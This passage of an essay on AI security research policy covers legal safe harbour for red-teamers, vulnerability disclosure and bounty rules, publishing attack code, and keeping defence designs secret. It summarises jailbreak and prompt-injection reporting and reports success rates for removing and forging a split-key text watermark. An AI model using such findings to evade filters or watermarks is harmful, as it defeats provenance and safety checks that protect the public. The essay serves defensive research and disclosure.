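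One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection depends on conduct, not status, so people who misuse what they find would not qualify. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after any misuse. It is weaker for account bans, because a ban can stop an attacker before they get a dangerous answer, and an exemption gives them more tries. Approval in advance is therefore more important for tests involving weapons than for tests involving, say, biased or copied images.

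The proposal is also limited because companies can waive their own legal claims but can't protect anyone from criminal charges. Generating some kinds of image is illegal whatever the purpose.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support researchers if a third party takes action against them. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne modelled the framework partly on the Justice Department's policy.

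The framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't authorise attacks on that model. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but adoption is optional, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has made the commitments. The announcement contains no promise about suspended accounts.

### Bounties, confidentiality and attack code

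A researcher with permission to test still needs somewhere to report the result. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% accepted reports about copying a model and 71% about prompt injection, but only 27% about jailbreaks. Someone who gets past an output filter may therefore find that the vendor doesn't regard this as a reportable flaw. Anthropic is an exception, since it pays bounties for universal jailbreaks.

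Reporting rules normally require whoever finds a flaw to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the vendor can fix it first. This works well for a filter, which the provider can retrain, but poorly for released weights, because a later fix will not reach copies people have already downloaded. Similarly, images already in circulation keep their old watermark even if the provider fixes the scheme.

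A bounty contract can go further and forbid publication without the company's consent. This keeps criminals from learning attacks that work, but it also lets the company decide what the public learns about them. The company could publish the number of successful attacks but withhold the evidence others would need to check what it counted as a success. A reasonable compromise would let participants publish the type of attack, the effort required and the result after a fixed delay, without the working prompts.

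Researchers who break a defence independently must decide for themselves whether to release their code. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods, but think withholding them is more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. They described their attacks in detail, printed examples, and informed the companies whose models they used in the human competition. Milis and colleagues plan to release their experiment code. They point out that their detector-guided attacks can't work against a provider that keeps its detector private.

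Publishing working attack code helps defenders most when it makes a strong test easy to run and repeat. Without the code, other researchers have to rebuild the attack, and if their version fails, nobody can be sure whether the defence held or the copy was faulty. Attackers benefit most from published code when nobody can repair the target. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for an attack on a research prototype or a filter that the provider can update than for one on a watermark already present in millions of images. For jailbreaks that extract weapons information, researchers can publish nearly everything of scientific value without the prompts.

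### The argument over secrecy

Keeping a defence's design secret is useful in practice because attackers have limited time and must spend some of it guessing how the defence works. Their guesses also produce failed attempts that the provider can notice. Kerckhoffs's principle advises only against depending on this secrecy, so a provider may test a defence against fully informed attackers and then keep the details private as an extra layer of protection.

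The main argument against secrecy is that it can fail everywhere at once. An employee may leak the design, a contractor may lose it, or an outsider may work it out from the system's behaviour. If there were a 2% chance of this each month, the design would have about an even chance of staying secret for three years (0.98³⁶ ≈ 48%). Once one attacker publishes the design, anyone can use it. The provider may go on trusting the defence for some time before finding out.

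The split-key watermark shows how large such a failure could be. Milis and colleagues trace the idea to a 1997 proposal for video, and write that the security of that approach "is secrecy, not cryptography". While the private key stays secret, attackers who see the public token scores and edit 10% of the words get past both of the provider's tests in 32.4% of removal attempts and 18.4% of forgery attempts. When Milis and colleagues made both keys public, which is roughly what a leak would do, removal succeeded 97.8% of the time and forgery 48.3%. The tampering test would probably help little in that case, because an attacker who can see both signals has no reason to change one more than the other.

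A provider can recover more easily from a leaked key than from a leaked design, because it can generate a new key for future texts. But it would still need the old key to check older texts, and a forger could claim that a new text was written before the key changed.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people looking for flaws. A company that hides its filter's design, bans people who probe it and restricts what bounty participants may publish will hear of fewer breaks, whether or not the filter is good. This drawback is the hardest to measure because there is no record of the breaks that went unreported.

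The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether the provider can replace the secret and how well the defence works without it. Nasr and colleagues tested the second factor on MELON by running the same attack with and without knowledge of its design. The gap between the two results shows how much of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing the design. A provider could do the same with a hosted filter by giving one group of testers the full design and another only the public interface, then publishing both success rates.
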